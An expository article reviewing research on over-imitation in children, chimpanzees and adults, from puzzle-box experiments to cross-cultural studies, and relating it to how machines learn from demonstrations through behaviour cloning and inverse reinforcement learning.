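# Over-imitation in children and what it implies for machines that learn from demonstrations

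## What over-imitation is, and how people and machines learn from demonstrations

Over-imitation is copying steps in a demonstration that visibly do nothing to bring about the result. Psychologists have studied it since 2005, mostly with young children and puzzle boxes. In the standard task, an adult sits beside a child with a see-through box containing a small prize. The adult taps the top of the box with a stick, which moves nothing, then opens a door in the front and takes out the prize. The adult puts the prize back and gives the child a turn. Many children between three and five tap the box and then open the door, although they can see that the tap never touched the prize or the door.

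Engineers often train robots and other software on recordings of people doing a task, which raises a similar issue. Some of the steps people take in the recordings come from habit, mistaken beliefs or custom and don't affect the physical result. A program that learns from the recordings will either copy those steps or leave them out, even if its designers never thought about them.

The boxes vary a good deal. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), a study of children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, the box was clear polycarbonate. The demonstrator used a rod with a magnetic tip to slide a bolt off the top, pushed the rod through the hole that the bolt had covered, and struck a false ceiling inside the box several times. None of this helped to get the reward. The demonstrator then got it by moving a second cover on the front of the box, putting the rod into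 the hole behind it and pulling the reward out of a tunnel.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, coined the term and also used plainer objects. In one warm-up the experimenter tapped the side of a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. In the test, the experimenter showed the child how to get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar object, reset the object out of the child's view, told the child "You can get it out however you want" and left the room. Lyons and colleagues also gave the test objects to 62 children of about the same age who had not watched anyone open them, and only a small minority operated the useless parts. Studies need such a comparison group because a child may pull a bolt on top of a box simply to play with it.

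### Where the definition stops

In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 54 published studies and defined over-imitation as "imitation of perceivably causally unnecessary actions in relation to the goal" of what the demonstrator does. They count only deliberate behavior as an action, so a slip of the hand does not qualify.

Copying on an opaque box does not count as over-imitation because of the word "perceivably". When the walls are black, nobody watching can tell whether the tap releases a catch, so copying the whole sequence is a sensible way to learn how the box works. In the 2005 experiment that started this line of research, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten gave chimpanzees and children both an opaque box and a clear one. Only the copying on the clear box is evidence about over-imitation.

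Copying an odd but effective method does not count as over-imitation either. An infant who watches an adult switch on a touch-sensitive lamp with her head, and then does the same, has copied an awkward technique, but it does light the lamp. Nor does it count when children copy the use of a tool to do what a hand would do more simply. Hoehl and colleagues use "faithful imitation" as the wider term for these cases and over-imitation together. They reserve "over-imitation" for copying extra steps that a demonstrator adds to a sequence that would succeed without them. They also do not apply the term to speech. Words are entirely conventional, so it makes little sense to ask which part of a word a child could have left out as causally irrelevant.

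The definition doesn't settle who must perceive that an action is unnecessary. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) objects that many studies assume a child understands an object if it is physically transparent, when children misjudge which actions matter even on very simple objects. Hoehl and colleagues raise a similar doubt. A bolt on the outside of a clear container looks incapable of affecting the prize inside, but a child who has used a remote control has already seen a button act on something it does not touch. If the child thinks the bolt might work, copying the adult is closer to ordinary learning about an unfamiliar device than to over-imitation. Comparison groups help only partly. Children who opened the 2007 objects without a demonstration mostly left the useless parts alone, which showed that children their age could understand the mechanism.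 This did not show that a child who has just watched an adult pull the bolt on purpose still sees it the same way.

Whether an action is unnecessary also depends on the goal. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) opens with the example of people who clink their glasses before they drink. The clink doesn't help them drink, but it is most of the point of a toast. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides that the goal is to get the prize and judges every other step by whether it serves that goal. The child isn't told this, and may have formed a different idea of what the adult was trying to do.

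Some psychologists dislike the "over" in "over-imitation", since a child who copies the tap may add nothing to what the adult did. Hoehl and colleagues keep the word because scores of studies already use it. They use it to mean only that the child copies more than the goal requires, and they say explicitly that they don't mean the habit serves children badly in ordinary life. The habit can still look strange. *The direct perception hypothesis* (2014) describes a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after watching a demonstration.

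Laboratories score over-imitation differently. Some record only whether the child performed any useless step, while others report the share of useless steps the child copied or the number of times the child repeated them. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Imitation and emulation

In this literature, imitation means copying the way a demonstrator acts, while emulation means achieving the demonstrator's result by one's own means. If a neighbour loosens a stuck jar lid by knocking it on the table, an observer who then knocks the lid on the table is imitating. An observer who sees that the lid can come off and holds it under the hot tap is emulating. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) describe emulation as learning only about the results of others' actions.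 They also question the older habit of classifying children as imitators and chimpanzees as emulators.

A New York Times reporter (2005) had his daughter, Charlotte, in Lyons's study and later watched the films. At the first session, the experimenter put a plastic turtle into the clear box and asked Charlotte to get it out. She ignored the door and tore off the whole front, which was attached with Velcro. At the second session, another adult slid the bolt and tapped the box before opening the door. Charlotte then copied every useless step. After one demonstration, she had given up a faster method she already knew. Her first solution was not strictly emulation, because nobody had yet shown her the box being opened, but an emulator could have used the same method. One child is weak evidence, though Lyons told the reporter that Charlotte was typical for her age.

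The two kinds of learning mix within a single attempt. One object in the 2007 study was a cage with a metal basket inside, and the adult's useless step was to turn the basket halfway round. Some children saw the adult do this by an awkward handle at the top. Of those who copied the turn, 78 percent used an easier grip, either the handle at the side or the wire mesh further out. Children copied the adult's technique more closely on other objects, and across the objects they matched the adult's way of working the parts 75 to 94 percent of the time. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children copy the sequence of changes the adult makes to the object but remain free to choose how they make each change.

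Most studies cannot distinguish copying movements from recreating effects. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) points out that over-imitation research has traditionally asked whether participants reproduce the irrelevant steps and has paid little attention to how they do so. "Over-imitation" therefore refers to which steps the learner reproduces, so a child can over-imitate with quite different movements from the adult's.

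### How a machine learns from a demonstration

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes two ways a human expert can teach a machine. The expert can reward the machine's good actions and penalise its bad ones, or perform the task and let the machine learn from the difference between its own behaviour and the expert's. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) argues that demonstrations are useful for tasks that people can do easily but cannot write down as a program. Folding a towel is one such task.

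For a machine, a demonstration is a record of the situations a demonstrator was in and the action they took in each. For example, a log from a car with a human driver records what the road looked like and how far the driver turned the wheel at each moment. It does not record the driver's reasons, and it usually includes no score for how good each action was.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. For example, a driver's policy at traffic lights might be to always stop at red, always go at green, and brake at amber about 70% of the time. The probabilities matter because people don't always act the same way in the same situation, so a learner that expects one fixed response will describe their behavior inaccurately.

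A reward function expresses an agent's goal in numbers. For example, a commuter might subtract one point for every minute of travel and ten for every change of trains, then use the totals to compare two routes she has never tried. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects reward and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more.

One of the two main ways to use a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this as turning imitation into ordinary supervised learning. This is how a spam filter learns from labelled emails, with the situation in place of the email and the demonstrator's action in place of the label. A kitchen apprentice who adds salt whenever the water boils, having noticed that the chef does, learns this way. The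 apprentice may be able to cook the dish perfectly without knowing what the salt is for.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the same record to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. A program can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well by that reward function. Suppose a colleague walks home along the river every evening although the main road is shorter. An observer might guess that she cares more about the view than about saving ten minutes, and predict that she would also take the scenic road on a drive. But she might dislike traffic, or want the exercise. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes the general difficulty that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

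Behaviour cloning roughly corresponds to what psychologists call imitation, and inverse reinforcement learning to emulation. A cloned policy reproduces actions, while a program that has inferred a reward function can reach the goal by a route the demonstrator never took. However, the psychologists' definition of over-imitation depends on what an observer could see to be unnecessary, and behaviour cloning doesn't estimate what any action causes. A cloned policy that taps the box hasn't overlooked evidence that the tap is useless, because its training doesn't involve judging whether actions are useful. Inverse reinforcement learning can also produce a useless tap if the method wrongly infers that the demonstrator likes tapping, since the program will then treat tapping as part of the goal.

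### One box, ten demonstrations

One example lets us compare children and machines on the same problem. A demonstrator taps the top of a box and then opens its door. Opening the box earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1, so tapping and then opening earns 8, while opening alone earns 9. The tap wastes 1 point. The learner watches ten demonstrations. In nine, the demonstrator taps before opening the door, and in the other, the door opens just the same without the tap.

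This example is the experimenters' puzzle box with prices added. Hoehl and colleagues describe the usual study as an unnecessary action, such as tapping on a box with a stick, followed by a necessary action, such as opening its door, and then the effect. The prices let us measure waste, and the tenth demonstration represents the inconsistency of real people. The learner sees only who did what and whether the box opened, not the prices.

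The tap is a non-functional step, meaning one that does not help bring about the physical result, but this does not explain why the demonstrator does it. The demonstrator may believe that the tap loosens the door, which would make it a superstitious action, one that a person performs in the false belief that it works. It may be a habit left over from an older box whose door used to stick. It may be a custom in the demonstrator's family, where a guest who did not tap would seem rude. Or the description may be wrong, and the tap does something the learner has not noticed, such as warning a pet mouse that lives inside. All four explanations can fit the same ten records. The tenth demonstration is evidence against the idea that the door needs a tap to open, but it does not show whether the demonstrator neglected a custom or lapsed from a habit, and it does not rule out the mouse.

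Whether a learner should copy a step it cannot explain depends on why the demonstrator took it. If the tap is a superstition or a habit, the learner should drop it and save 1. If it is a custom that applies to the learner too, or a kindness to the mouse, the figures above are incomplete and the learner should probably keep it. Psychologists disagree about which conclusion children draw, and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) list several of the rival accounts. On one, the child wrongly believes that every deliberate step is causally relevant. On another, the child believes that everyone ought to follow the steps, so that leaving one out is a mistake. On a third, the child assumes that every step is somehow relevant, copies them all at first, and refines the routine later. Designers make the same choice for a machine when they pick its training method. Behaviour cloning will keep the tap about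 as often as it occurs in the records, whatever the reason for it, while the result of inverse reinforcement learning depends on which goals and false beliefs the designers allow the method to attribute to the demonstrator.

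## Who copies unnecessary steps: children, chimpanzees and adults

The evidence that children and other apes differ in copying unnecessary steps comes largely from experiments with one pair of boxes. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) asked whether observers who can see how a device works will stop copying the demonstrator in detail and look for a shorter way. They predicted that chimpanzees would do this and that children possibly would too.

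### The clear box and the opaque box

The two boxes were about 20 centimetres across and had the same parts inside, but one was clear and the other opaque. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a smaller hole in the front, covered by a door. The front hole led to a sloping tube with food at the bottom, and anyone who opened the door and pushed in an aluminium rod could pull the food out. A rod pushed into the top hole hit a polycarbonate barrier that kept it away from the tube. An observer could see this happen in the clear box, but had no way to tell with the opaque box whether the top hole mattered.

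The demonstrator hit the bolt three times, removed it and pushed the rod into the top hole. Then she opened the door and used the same rod to get the food from the front. The tube was black in both boxes and the food was in black plastic, so an animal that went straight to the front could not have been following the sight or smell of food.

The chimpanzees were twelve wild-born two- to six-year-olds at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, which mainly takes in victims of the bushmeat trade. Six began with the opaque box and six with the clear one. Each sat beside the demonstrator or on her lap and watched three demonstrations before its first try, then one more before each of its next two. After a rest of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box.

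Horner and Whiten counted how often each animal put the rod into either hole and worked out what share of those insertions went into the useless one. An animal that used each hole once would score 50 percent, and one that ignored the top would score zero. They later ran the same test with 16 children aged three and four from nurseries in St Andrews and Dundee, with a sticker in place of the food. These are the median shares for each group:

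| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% (opaque) | 6% (clear) |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% (clear) | 8% (opaque) |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% (opaque) | 80% (clear) |
| Children, clear box first | 75% (clear) | 80% (opaque) |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box often used the top hole, then almost stopped when they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box hardly used it. Both patterns appeared on the first try, so the animals had not learned by trial and error that the top hole was useless.

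The chimpanzees that moved from the clear box to the opaque one kept ignoring the top hole, although they could no longer see the barrier. Horner and Whiten suggest the chimpanzees may have applied what they had learned from the clear box. But they may also have just repeated a method that had already got them food, and the data fit both explanations.

Habit can't explain the children's results, because half of them began with the clear box and used the top hole heavily from the start. A score of 80 percent means four insertions into the useless hole for every one into the useful hole. The children also copied how the demonstrator opened the box. She pushed the bolt out and lifted the door for some children, and dragged the bolt and slid the door for others, and the typical child always used the method she had seen. The chimpanzees partly matched the method for the door. Those that had watched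 the demonstrator lift it lifted it 96 percent of the time, and those that had watched her slide it lifted it 33 percent of the time. They did not match the method for the bolt, because most of them found that the rod would fit through a small gap behind it and left the bolt where it was.

### Did the chimpanzees understand the barrier?

A chimpanzee might ignore the top hole because it sees that the hole is useless, or because it paid little attention to the demonstrator. Horner and Whiten ran two further tests on the same twelve animals to find out whether they had the knowledge the first explanation requires.

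In the first test, each chimpanzee chose between two rakes whose handles stuck through the bars of the room. One rake was touching a piece of food or would catch it when pulled, and the other would miss. The median score over ten trials was 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the second test, the animals chose between two boxes, each with a rake in front and a visible piece of banana. A transparent panel blocked the way to one of the pieces. The median score over eight trials was 75 percent, and three animals made no mistakes. So the chimpanzees had some grasp that a tool must touch the food and that a clear panel can prevent this, although most made errors.

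The children did not take these tests. Horner and Whiten relied on earlier research in which children of this age correctly predicted which changes to a device would matter. The 2007 study by Lyons and colleagues provides better evidence, though with different objects, because its untaught children mostly left the useless parts alone.

The procedure also differed between the species. In a pilot study, the children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could do it. In the main study, she therefore left the room while each child worked on the box. She told the children that they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker and that she would not be able to see them, and a hidden camera recorded what they did. The chimpanzees' experimenter stayed with them. This difference probably doesn't explain the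 result, because being alone should make children less likely to copy to please an adult, and they copied anyway. In the pilot, children had copied whether the experimenter stayed or left, and even when the demonstrator was a glove puppet.

Other limits are harder to dismiss. Only six chimpanzees were tested in each order, and only three in each combination of order and method. The demonstrator was human, so only the children watched a member of their own species. The chimpanzees also knew humans well because they had grown up in a sanctuary. Horner and Whiten argue that these chimpanzees had much less intense contact with people than apes raised in human homes, and that the results therefore probably apply to chimpanzees in general.

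Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010), in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, dispute that the chimpanzees imitated the demonstrator on the opaque box. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so one that watches a person do this may learn only that the top hole is worth poking. On this reading, the chimpanzees never imitated the demonstrator's actions on either box. They learned where to poke, and stopped poking the top hole when they could see that the stick could not reach the food from there.

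The main result holds despite this objection, because the chimpanzees still used what they could see to decide which part of the demonstration to follow. But the objection does limit how far the result extends. If chimpanzees rarely copy actions as such, they might omit a tap on the lid of an opaque box as readily as on a clear one, and we couldn't infer from the omission whether they judged the tap useless. The chimpanzees showed no sign of copying how the demonstrator handled the bolt, which hints that they do rarely copy actions.

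Tennie and colleagues also compared 74 two-year-old children with 36 great apes (21 chimpanzees, the rest bonobos, gorillas and orangutans). They used puzzle boxes that each opened in two ways, and trained 20 of the apes to demonstrate to members of their own species. The children copied from their first try. The apes showed some copying, but only when the researchers averaged over several tries. The boxes had no useless steps, so the experiment did not test over-imitation. It suggests that having a human demonstrator is not the only reason apes copy less than children.

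### Bonobos, orangutans and chimpanzee fashions

Researchers have looked for over-imitation in other great apes and have not found it. Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie tested bonobos, and Mark Nielsen and E. Widjojo tested captive orangutans. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans go straight for the goal and skip any action they identify as irrelevant.

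Other experiments suggest that apes do not often copy bodily movements. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, removed the physical information from their demonstrations, so the chimpanzees could learn only from the movements, which they did not copy. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, recognize successful actions, but fail to imitate them*, found that chimpanzees could recognise when a person was using the bodily actions that had solved a problem before, but did not use those actions on their own turn.

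Chimpanzees raised by people are a partial exception. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees had much less of this kind of contact with people. In *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues had a man operate six devices in odd ways, by pressing them with his forehead or foot or by sitting on them. His hands were sometimes free and sometimes occupied. The chimpanzees copied the odd method more when his hands were free, as human infants do in this kind of test. The odd methods did work the devices, so this is not over-imitation in the sense defined earlier, but it shows that some chimpanzees will copy an awkward technique when the demonstrator seems to have chosen it on purpose.

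The strongest challenge to the idea that chimpanzees copy only what works comes from outside the laboratory. *Symbolic Signal Use in Wild Chimpanzee Gestural Communication* describes a female at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia who repeatedly put a piece of grass in her ear and left it there. Others in her group soon did the same, with no known benefit. In a wild community in Uganda, able-bodied chimpanzees took up an unusual way of scratching their backs from one whose hands a snare had damaged. *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* attributes this to imitation. Chimpanzees may be generally inclined to copy one another, which helps them overall because much of what they copy is useful.

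These cases are hard to compare with the box experiments. Field observers had no comparison group that had never seen the grass, so they infer copying from the way the behaviour spread. The situations also differ in ways that might matter. A chimpanzee with grass in its ear had spent a long time among others who wore it, and had no food to gain. Horner and Whiten's animals saw a few demonstrations by a person, each ending with a reward. Chimpanzees might copy a pointless fashion from their companions and still drop a pointless step when they are trying to get food. If so, chimpanzees and children would differ less than "apes copy only what works" suggests, and the difference would be clearest in tasks with a physical goal.

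### Adults, and people who did not know they were in an experiment

People do not seem to grow out of over-imitation. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 84 adults, with an average age of 21, how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Each adult watched two women open it. Those who saw both women perform five useless actions before opening the door copied an average of 3.7 of them. Those who saw one woman perform the useless actions and the other go straight to the door copied an average of only 1.0. Whether the women stayed in the room afterwards made no significant difference.

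McGuigan and colleagues then gave 31 students four demonstrations, three with the useless actions and one without. The students copied 2.8 of the five actions on average, and it made no significant difference whether three people had each performed them once or one person had performed them three times. Seeing the shorter way once therefore did little to stop the copying. In the running example, a larger majority of the demonstrations include the tap, so it is reasonable to guess that many adults would copy it too.

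After each student finished, an experimenter pointed to a second box on a shelf behind them. She said it was for the next participant and asked the student to check whether the reward was inside. Believing the experiment was over, the students performed between 0.1 and 0.5 useless actions on average, so they evidently knew these actions were unnecessary. McGuigan and colleagues explain the earlier copying as a tendency to go along with the majority.

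This evidence leaves open whether adults copy only when they think somebody is studying them, and *Social Learning in the Real-World* is the best test of that. The researchers put a clear puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When someone came near, a woman who appeared to be another visitor opened the box, useless steps included, and then left. Of 100 visitors who saw this, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps when they tried the box. Of 121 who had not seen it, only 18 did. The rates did not differ significantly between children aged four to nine, older children and adults. Of the 84, 78 also moved the bolt the way the woman had. All of the visitors later said they had not realised they were in an experiment.

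The researchers did not assign visitors to the two groups at random, but put anyone who started on the box before the demonstration into the comparison group. They included only people who got the note out, and instead of filming them, they wrote down afterwards what each person had done. These weaknesses seem unlikely to produce a gap as large as 84 percent against 15 percent.

Adults at the zoo copied the unnecessary steps, whereas the students had stopped as soon as they thought the experiment was over. The two situations differed in more than the presence of an experimenter. The students had already opened a similar box, had seen someone open it without the extra steps, and had been asked simply to check whether something was inside, which made the goal very clear. The zoo visitors had only seen one stranger play an unfamiliar game one way, and could have taken the extra steps to be part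 of the fun. I think adults copy useless steps when they have little else to go on or when most of what they have seen includes those steps, and that being watched increases this copying but isn't necessary for it.

Young children are harder to discourage from copying unnecessary steps. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) showed preschoolers a video of someone opening a puzzle box in two steps, and the children copied it. The same children then watched a four-step version with irrelevant actions and copied those too, although they had just used the shorter method. Older preschoolers did this more than younger ones.

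Whether over-imitation keeps increasing into adulthood is less clear. Earlier laboratory studies found that adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children, while the zoo study found no difference. *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* (Ransom, LaGrant and colleagues, 2022) compared 57 young adults with 36 children aged four to six on a box that took 12 actions to open. The demonstrator added 14 unnecessary actions, and the children watched twice and the adults once. The adults imitated more faithfully, and the children were more likely to find a new solution. But the box was opaque, which makes copying more sensible, and adults may be better at remembering a sequence of 26 actions.

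### Children in different cultures

Most of the participants so far lived in Britain, the United States or Australia, so the habit might have come from Western schooling or from the way Western parents teach. Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli tested this in southern Africa and found that children in Bushman communities copied about as faithfully as children in Western cities. ("Bushman" has a derogatory history, but researchers use it because it is the term these communities choose.)

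Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022), in *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, returned to such communities with a new task. Their final sample was 39 Bushman children from two areas of South Africa and 48 children from Brisbane, all aged three to six. In each of two demonstrations, an adult tapped a small cube on the lid of a box three times, which did nothing, and then used a stick to push the cube against a rod, which opened one side of the box. Over two tries, the Bushman children tapped an average of 5.1 times and the Brisbane children 5.8. The researchers excluded one Brisbane child who tapped 57 times on the first try and 62 on the second. Children who had not seen the tap almost never did it.

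Results from the Congo Basin are less uniform. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, found that watching a demonstration led participants to perform more useless actions. People who saw no demonstration performed few useless actions, and most of these did not match the demonstrated ones, which suggests that these people were exploring the box. But few people in that group chose to touch the box, so Berl and Hewlett could not rule out small differences in how the Aka and Ngandu would treat it without a demonstration.

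*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) summarises Berl and Hewlett's results as showing that children without formal schooling in this part of the world over-imitated only from about age seven. In Britain and Australia, children already do so at three and four. One possible reason is that school teaches children to copy adults even when they can't see why. Another is that young children in these communities learn more by joining in everyday work than by watching demonstrations, so a stranger's demonstration with a plastic box means less to them. A single study with small groups can't show which explanation is right.

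Frick and colleagues compared 208 children aged 5 to 12 in a French city and in rural Serbia. Each child had a pipe cleaner and a piece of string and tried to get a small bucket with a prize in it out of a tall glass jar. Most failed and then watched an adult bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. For some of these children, the adult first put the string in a circle around the jar, which did not help. About a third of the children who saw this step copied it. Boys copied it more often than girls, but the French and Serbian children did not differ.

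That rate is far below those from the puzzle boxes, as Frick and colleagues had expected, because the task had an obvious practical purpose. The children had also tried the task and failed, so they understood the problem before they saw the adult's solution. The same children might have copied much more on a puzzle box. Differences in rates between countries may therefore reflect differences in the tasks used.

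### When copying has a price

On most puzzle boxes the extra steps take only a few seconds, and the child gets the prize either way. Nielsen and colleagues designed a box that gave children fewer toys if they copied. It had two compartments with a sliding rod between them, so that opening one locked the other. After the demonstration, the adult put one toy in the compartment she had opened and two in the one she had locked. Over two tries, a child who copied her would get two toys, and a child who opened the other compartment could get four.

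The children mostly copied and gave up the larger reward. Those who had watched the tap and the opening collected an average of 2.2 toys, as did those who had watched only the opening. A third group watched nothing and had to work out the box for themselves. They collected an average of 1.6, which was not significantly different. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that over-imitation was "not costly in the ways commonly assumed".

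I think this conclusion is right about the tap but needs a qualification. As Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge, the tap only took the children extra time, because those who copied the opening without the tap ended up with the same number of toys. The children lost toys by copying the adult's choice of side. The loss was large, since the adult had shown them how the rod worked, and a child who used this knowledge could have had four toys. Instead, they did no better than children who had seen no demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that children will follow an adult into a poor choice, but not how much they would give up to copy a step that is merely useless.

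Zhao (2023) gave preschool children the chance to copy an adult's actions, but copying meant losing stickers. The children faithfully copied actions that looked like a ritual, but ignored those that did not and collected the maximum number of stickers. In *Do children imitate even when it is costly* (2023), 97 children aged four to six watched someone stack materials in a task where they could also collect marshmallows. When the goal seemed to be a tower, children copied the steps for building it even though this left them with fewer marshmallows. Otherwise, many still stacked the materials but found their own way to get more marshmallows.

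Children can also go against other people's choices for a better prize. Nielsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Emily Burdett and others in which three- to five-year-olds saw most of a group choose one way of opening a box. The children followed the majority when they did not know what was inside, but chose the other way when they knew it led to colourful animal stickers and the majority's way led to plain black ones. The demonstrators were children on video, and children copy adults more readily than they copy other children.

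In the running example, the tap uses up 1 of a possible 9 points. The puzzle-box results suggest that many children would give up that point. The sticker and marshmallow results suggest that they would give up more only if the tap seemed to be the purpose of the activity or part of a ceremony. Later sections discuss why looking like a ritual matters so much.

### How far the results are comparable

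Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) argue in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* that tasks, scoring and procedures vary so much between studies that it is hard to tell whether groups of children really differ or only the experiments do. Several of their criticisms apply even more strongly to comparisons between species.

The tasks used to study over-imitation are too similar to one another and too different from many cultural practices. Frick and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 60 percent of over-imitation studies had used Horner and Whiten's box, where the demonstrator uses the same rod for the useless step and the useful one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that children copy a useless step more when it involves the same tool as the useful step. One possible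 reason is that the tool's obvious usefulness makes everything done with it look relevant. The high rates of copying in the literature may therefore partly result from using one rod for both steps. Nearly all of the tasks also end with a visible result, such as an open door or a toy in the hand. Marin and colleagues point out that many cultural practices, such as preparing bread for the spirits of ancestors, do not. The experiments provide little evidence about how children copy those practices.

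Studies also differ in how they score over-imitation. If researchers record only whether a child performed the useless action, a child who taps once gets the same score as one who taps three times, as the adult did, or five times, and often the same score as one who taps after opening the door. Horner and Whiten's measure instead rises with each extra poke into the top hole. Their 80 percent for children is the share of a child's insertions that went into the top hole, while the zoo study's 84 percent is the share of people who did anything useless at all. The similar figures therefore don't show that four-year-olds in 2005 and adults in 2016 over-imitated to about the same degree.

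Experimenters also differ in what they say and do around the task. Children ask questions and comment on what is happening, and some try to correct the demonstrator. Experimenters may answer with a set phrase such as "do it however you want" or respond more freely, and they often don't report which. Many also play with the children beforehand to put them at ease, but they seldom describe this, although children might copy someone they have just played with more, or less, than a stranger. Chimpanzees can't ask questions or make use of the answers. Horner and Whiten sensibly told the children in their study that they could do whatever they thought necessary, but they couldn't tell the chimpanzees this. The chimpanzees may not have shared the children's expectation that they should copy the demonstrator.

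The rewards also differed. Marin and colleagues note that a reward can change how hard a child tries and what she thinks the task is about, and that experimenters often don't make clear whether she can keep it. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees worked for food, and the children for a cartoon sticker. A child who doesn't care much about the sticker may enjoy playing with the bolt more than winning the prize, so she has little reason to skip the extra steps. A chimpanzee that wants the food has a reason to hurry. Nobody has shown that rewards explain the difference between the species, but a comparison that gives food to one and stickers to the other can't rule it out.

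These problems matter much less for comparisons within a single experiment, where everyone has the same task, scoring and rewards. For example, the chimpanzees used the top hole of the opaque box and then stopped using it on the clear one. The zoo visitors who saw the useless steps performed them far more often than visitors who did not see them, and the Bushman and Brisbane children tapped the cube about equally often on the same apparatus. Comparisons between experiments are much weaker, including the claim that over-imitation starts later in the Congo Basin than in Britain. Marin and colleagues offer a planning guide and a checklist to help future researchers report enough detail for such comparisons.

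## Copying as mistaken causal learning

Children may copy useless steps because watching an adult perform the steps persuades them that the steps work. Lyons, Young and Keil proposed this explanation in *The hidden structure of overimitation* and called the process automatic causal encoding. They proposed that when a child watches an adult act on purpose on an unfamiliar object, she automatically registers each purposeful action as necessary for the result, even when she can see that it achieved nothing. Her idea of how the object works changes to match. In the running example, she now believes that tapping the lid helps open the box's door, so she taps it for the same reason that she would turn a key in a locked door. She is trying to get the prize efficiently, but she has a false belief about the box.

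Lyons, Young and Keil argue that this way of learning usually serves children well. Children grow up among devices whose workings they cannot see, and an adult who knows a device is a good guide to which parts of it matter. Adults learn this way deliberately, as when someone watches a colleague use an unfamiliar coffee machine and assumes that every button she presses does something. On this hypothesis, young children make the same assumption automatically, so they make mistakes when the adult does something pointless.

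Earlier writers had attributed the copying to habit, the fun of a shared game, or a feeling that the adult expected it. If they were right, children should stop copying when they have good reasons to. But if children copy because they have a false belief about the object, those reasons should make little difference, because even a child in a hurry does whatever she thinks is necessary. Lyons, Young and Keil therefore tried several ways of getting children to stop.

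### Training, a trick and a warning

An experimenter first taught 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. He began with a toy dinosaur in a jar, which he took out after a series of steps that included an unnecessary one with a feather. He explained that the dinosaur would not come out unless he unscrewed the lid, and asked the child which steps he had needed. He praised correct answers. After a wrong one, he showed the child that the dinosaur came out without the feather. He repeated the training with seven other familiar containers, giving no feedback on the last two so that he could test what the child had learned. Of the children aged four and over, 76 percent got both right, compared with 41 percent of the younger ones.

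By now the children knew that this man often did unnecessary things and that he was pleased when they noticed. He then opened two of three unfamiliar objects in front of each child, using a useless step each time, and gave the child a turn alone with each one. The objects were the Puzzle Box, which had a useless bolt, the Cage, which had a turning basket, and the Dome. The 62 children who saw no demonstration had received the same training.

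The paper compares the two groups with odds ratios. A group's odds are the number of children who did something divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. For working the useless part, the ratio was 147 on the Puzzle Box, 21.9 on the Cage and 5.1 on the Dome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of the children who had seen no demonstration worked the useless part of each object. The ratios would then mean that about 94 percent of the children who had seen one did so on the Puzzle Box, 71 percent on the Cage and 36 percent on the Dome. The demonstration had a clear effect on all three objects, but the size of the effect differed greatly.

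Children who did well in the training copied as often as those who did badly. Lyons, Young and Keil take this to mean that children could not apply their skill at spotting useless steps to an unfamiliar object, even though its workings were just as visible. But the children may instead have seen that the bolt was useless and pulled it for some other reason. The researchers inferred the children's beliefs from what the children did with the objects.

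The next experiment led the children to think the study was over. The experimenter gave each child a prize, and an assistant brought the objects back in for the next participant. The experimenter then said he was in a rush and worried that the assistant had forgotten to put the turtles inside, and asked the child to check. A child who had only been playing along with the experiment now had a reason to take the shortest route. Copying showed no statistically significant drop on the Cage and the Dome. It fell sharply on the Puzzle Box, although the children still worked the bolt about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

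In another experiment, the experimenter warned 29 new children before he opened the Puzzle Box or the Dome. He reminded them of the feather and said, "I might do something that's silly and extra." He told them to do only what they had to do, and repeated the instruction before he left the room. These children copied about as much as the children in the first experiment.

| Object | Odds ratio against children who saw no demonstration | When children thought the study was over | After an explicit warning |
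|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle Box | 147 | Large fall (odds ratio 6.9) | No significant change |
| Cage | 21.9 | No significant change | Not tested |
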